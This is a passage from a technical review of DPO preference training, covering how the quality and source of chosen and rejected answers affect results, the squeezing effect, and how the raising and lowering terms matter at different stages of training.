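If β = 0.1 and a bad answer makes up 1% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, the formula multiplies its probability by 0.05¹⁰, which is practically zero. Doubling its share of the rejected answers makes no visible difference, so two very different sets of rejected answers can lead to nearly the same policy.

Under the same formula, the rejected answers can also matter a lot. An answer that makes up 30% of the chosen and 10% of the rejected answers gets a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If its share of the rejected answers rises to 20%, the factor drops to 58. Real datasets are far from this ideal, because almost any long answer appears once or never, and the effect on other answers depends on how the network generalises.

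The experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length and averaged over three runs. The model scored 12.7% before DPO.

| What varied | Scores |
|---|---|
| Rejected answer: worst, low, medium, high (chosen: best) | 36.5, 34.5, 34.2, 33.6 |
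| Chosen answer: low, medium, high, best (rejected: worst) | 25.8, 26.7, 30.9, 36.5 |

Changing the chosen answer moved the score by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for changing the rejected one. In another comparison, the researchers kept the same chosen answers and widened the reward gap by picking worse rejected ones, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

These results don't contradict those of Cai and colleagues, who never varied the chosen answers and so can't tell whether chosen or rejected answers matter more. The two experiments also differed in what they varied, since one ranked rejected answers by quality and the other took them from different models and made sure that all were wrong. When the Llama model wrote some of the rejected answers itself, their source mattered more than their quality tier. Replacing 10% of the existing data in this way raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4.

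The students also differed in how much they could still learn from the chosen answers. Cai and colleagues' students had already trained on 75,752 GPT-4o solutions, and further SFT on the chosen answers changed their pass rates by only −0.2 to +1.6 points, so the choice of rejected answers could determine the outcome. The Llama model had much more to gain from better chosen answers. A developer whose chosen answers are mediocre should probably improve those first.

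### What the student's own answers contribute

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also gives a reason why the student's own answers might be weak rejected answers. Suppose the model writes a fresh rejected answer at every step while the chosen answers stay fixed. The gradient of log π(y | x), averaged over answers drawn from π itself, is always zero because the probabilities must add up to 1. So at the start of training, the term that lowers the rejected answer's probability cancels on average, and for small β DPO amounts to SFT on the chosen answers plus a mild penalty for leaving the reference model. The two methods scored about the same on UltraFeedback, at 37.6 for DPO and 35.8 for SFT.

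The student failures in the coding experiment are different because the team kept only wrong answers. Let p be the student's chance of answering a prompt correctly, and let g be the gradient of an answer's log-probability. Since the overall average is zero,

p · E[g | right] + (1 − p) · E[g | wrong] = 0,

and so

−E[g | wrong] = p/(1 − p) · E[g | right].

Lowering the probability of the student's wrong answers is therefore the same, at first, as raising the probability of its right ones. This should raise the pass rate on the training problems.

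The harm that Cai and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause. The failures may have been a problem because they were collected before training began and not updated. As the student changes, its old failures stop being typical of what it writes, and the identity no longer holds. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new attempts, and in the GRPO experiments described earlier, discarding the wrong attempts made models worse. The failures may also have come from a more concentrated version of the student's distribution, or the improvement may not carry over to new problems. Repeating the coding experiment with fresh failures at each step would test the first explanation.

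### How bad should a rejected answer be?

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied this question with answers from a single model. They sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a reward model. When they followed the usual practice of choosing the best answer and rejecting the worst, results stagnated or got worse as the number of samples per prompt grew from 5 to 200.

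They then took seven answers per prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the models trained with the best answer as the chosen one.

| Rejected answer | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
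|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 deviation below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 deviation above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 deviations above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

All four models scored best when the rejected answer was two standard deviations below the mean. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and several neighbouring rows of the table are indistinguishable. The table clearly shows, however, that the rejected answer shouldn't be close in quality to the chosen one. Each model also scored slightly lower when the rejected answer was the very worst one. Pairs of the best and worst answers had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

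For everyday use, they suggest rejecting the worst of five random samples. This rule is convenient, but if scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, not the 2 that worked best in the comparison.

In *TPO*, Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) also recommend rejected answers of moderate quality for mathematics. They had ChatGPT score solutions from −100 to 100 and trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with four sets of wrong solutions as the rejected answers. The sets' average scores ranged from 7 to 86, and those with moderate averages worked best on two benchmarks. However, the sets overlapped heavily, and the lowest-scoring one had a standard deviation of 68, so it contained solutions of nearly every quality.

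A third argument favours better rejected answers. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, point out that a pair with a very poor rejected answer soon loses weight in training, so the model learns little from it. They rewrote unclear prompts so that the worse of two answers improved. Training with DPO on the rewritten prompts raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.8%, compared with 11.9% for the original prompts. But clearer prompts also improve the chosen answers, so we can't tell from this experiment which improvement helped.

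Contrastive learning has a similar debate over hard negatives. In Robinson and colleagues' image experiments, they improved how well the model represented shape and texture but worsened how well it represented colour. The max/min example involves the same trade-off. A close rejected answer helps if the student has already mastered what the two answers share.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring "bad" differently. Xiao and colleagues compare an answer with the model's other attempts, Liao and colleagues use a judge's score, and Cai and colleagues use likelihood. These measures can disagree, since an unlikely program may be only one character away from correct. All three groups found a problem with rejected answers that are too close to the chosen one or too likely. Rejected answers can also be too bad, as the results with gibberish and the worst of 200 samples show. Within those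 limits, the best choice varies by model and task, and a developer can find it only by trying a few sources of rejected answers.

### The squeezing effect

There is a theoretical reason to avoid training against unlikely answers. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer, most of the lost probability goes to the model's most likely answer, whatever that is. Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, and Ren and Danica Sutherland first described it in 2024.

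The arithmetic is easiest to see for a single token. A step of size η that lowers log p(y) changes the logits by

Δz_y = −η(1 − p_y) and Δz_i = +ηp_i for every other token i.

The more likely a token already is, the more its logit rises. The table shows one step with η = 1 for an invented vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
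| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing down D raises the probability of A by 0.08, although D's probability was only 0.01. The rest of the increase comes from B and C, even though neither was the rejected answer. Pushing down A instead spreads the probability out.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, treat this as a reason to ignore unlikely rejected answers. In their version of DPO for models that read images, the rejected answer's score is multiplied by

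w = σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor)/T),

where ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token, ℓ_floor is a threshold and T sets how sharply the weight changes. The weight is close to 1 for likely answers and close to 0 for very unlikely ones. On the multimodal benchmark MMMU, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored 74.6 with this method and 71.1 with ordinary DPO. Zhang and colleagues credit mainly the weight, but their method also changes the SFT stage before DPO.

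This advice seems to contradict Cai and colleagues' finding that unlikely failures work better, partly because "unlikely" covers a wide range. Even the least likely picks from the 0.5B model were recognisable attempts at the task, with a typical probability of about 0.5 per token under the reference model, compared with 0.8 for the likely picks from the 1.5B model. Gibberish is much less likely than that, and it was nearly useless in the coding experiment as well.

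The squeezing effect may even have helped the coding students. After SFT on correct programs, a student's most likely answer is often right, so concentrating probability on it makes sampled answers pass more often. Training on the student's own failures as rejected answers makes likely tokens less likely and spreads probability out. That would explain why the 14B student trained on its own failures did worst on single samples but nearly caught up over four samples. Measuring the entropy of the students' outputs would test this explanation. If it is right, smaller models' failures should help less on tasks that need varied answers and could do harm where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

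The one-token calculation covers only the lowering of the rejected answer, but DPO also raises the chosen answer. If the chosen token y⁺ and the rejected token y⁻ follow the same text, raising y⁺ changes the logits by η(e⁺ − p) and lowering y⁻ changes them by −η(e⁻ − p), where e⁺ and e⁻ have a 1 at the relevant token and zeros elsewhere. The sum is η(e⁺ − e⁻). The p terms cancel, which removes the extra push toward the most likely token. Squeezing can therefore occur in DPO only after the two answers diverge, or where one of the two changes affects other contexts more strongly than the other.

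### When in training the rejected answers matter

A calculation for one step also doesn't show what happens over a whole run. Wang and colleagues designed the measurements described in the first section for this reason. They call the fully trained model's answers to new prompts endpoints. At each earlier checkpoint, they compute

∇L_end · ∇L_term,

where L_end is the loss for imitating the endpoints and L_term is the raising or lowering part of the DPO loss. A positive product means that a small step on that term moves the model toward its eventual answers. The products agreed almost perfectly with the actual change in L_end after one step.

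The lowering term can guide a model on its own. Wang and colleagues applied the method to training that only makes unwanted answers less likely, which developers use to make models forget information. The products stayed positive throughout, so the model kept moving toward the same replacement answers even though nobody had specified any.

In DPO, as described earlier, the lowering term moved the model toward its final answers only late in training and only on prompts from a different dataset. Before that, it moved the model away from them. The final answers aren't necessarily good, so this doesn't show that the early push was harmful. When Wang and colleagues removed the lowering term early in training, the model won fewer comparisons, and the same happened when they removed the raising term late. In each phase, the term that isn't leading seems to restrain the one that is.

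They then trained with a schedule that starts with more weight on the chosen answers and gradually shifts it to the rejected ones. This improved win rates for every model they tried, over three runs each. The result seems slightly at odds with the removal test, because the schedule also weakens the lowering term early on. Weakening the term only early in training, while giving the chosen answers more weight, may do less damage than removing it.

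If the rejected answers matter most on unfamiliar prompts, changing their source should have a larger effect outside the training dataset. The coding experiment allows a rough check because Cai and colleagues also tested their students on four other programming benchmarks. The table shows the average lead, in percentage points, of students trained on smaller models' failures over students trained on the original model's failures, with one answer per problem.

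| Student | New KodCode problems | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 14B | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 32B | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 72B | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The lead was larger on the other benchmarks for three of the four students, but only the 72B model showed a clear difference. A better test would switch the source of the rejected answers halfway through training. If the late phase of training determines how a model responds to unfamiliar prompts, the source used in the second half should affect those responses more than the source used in the first.
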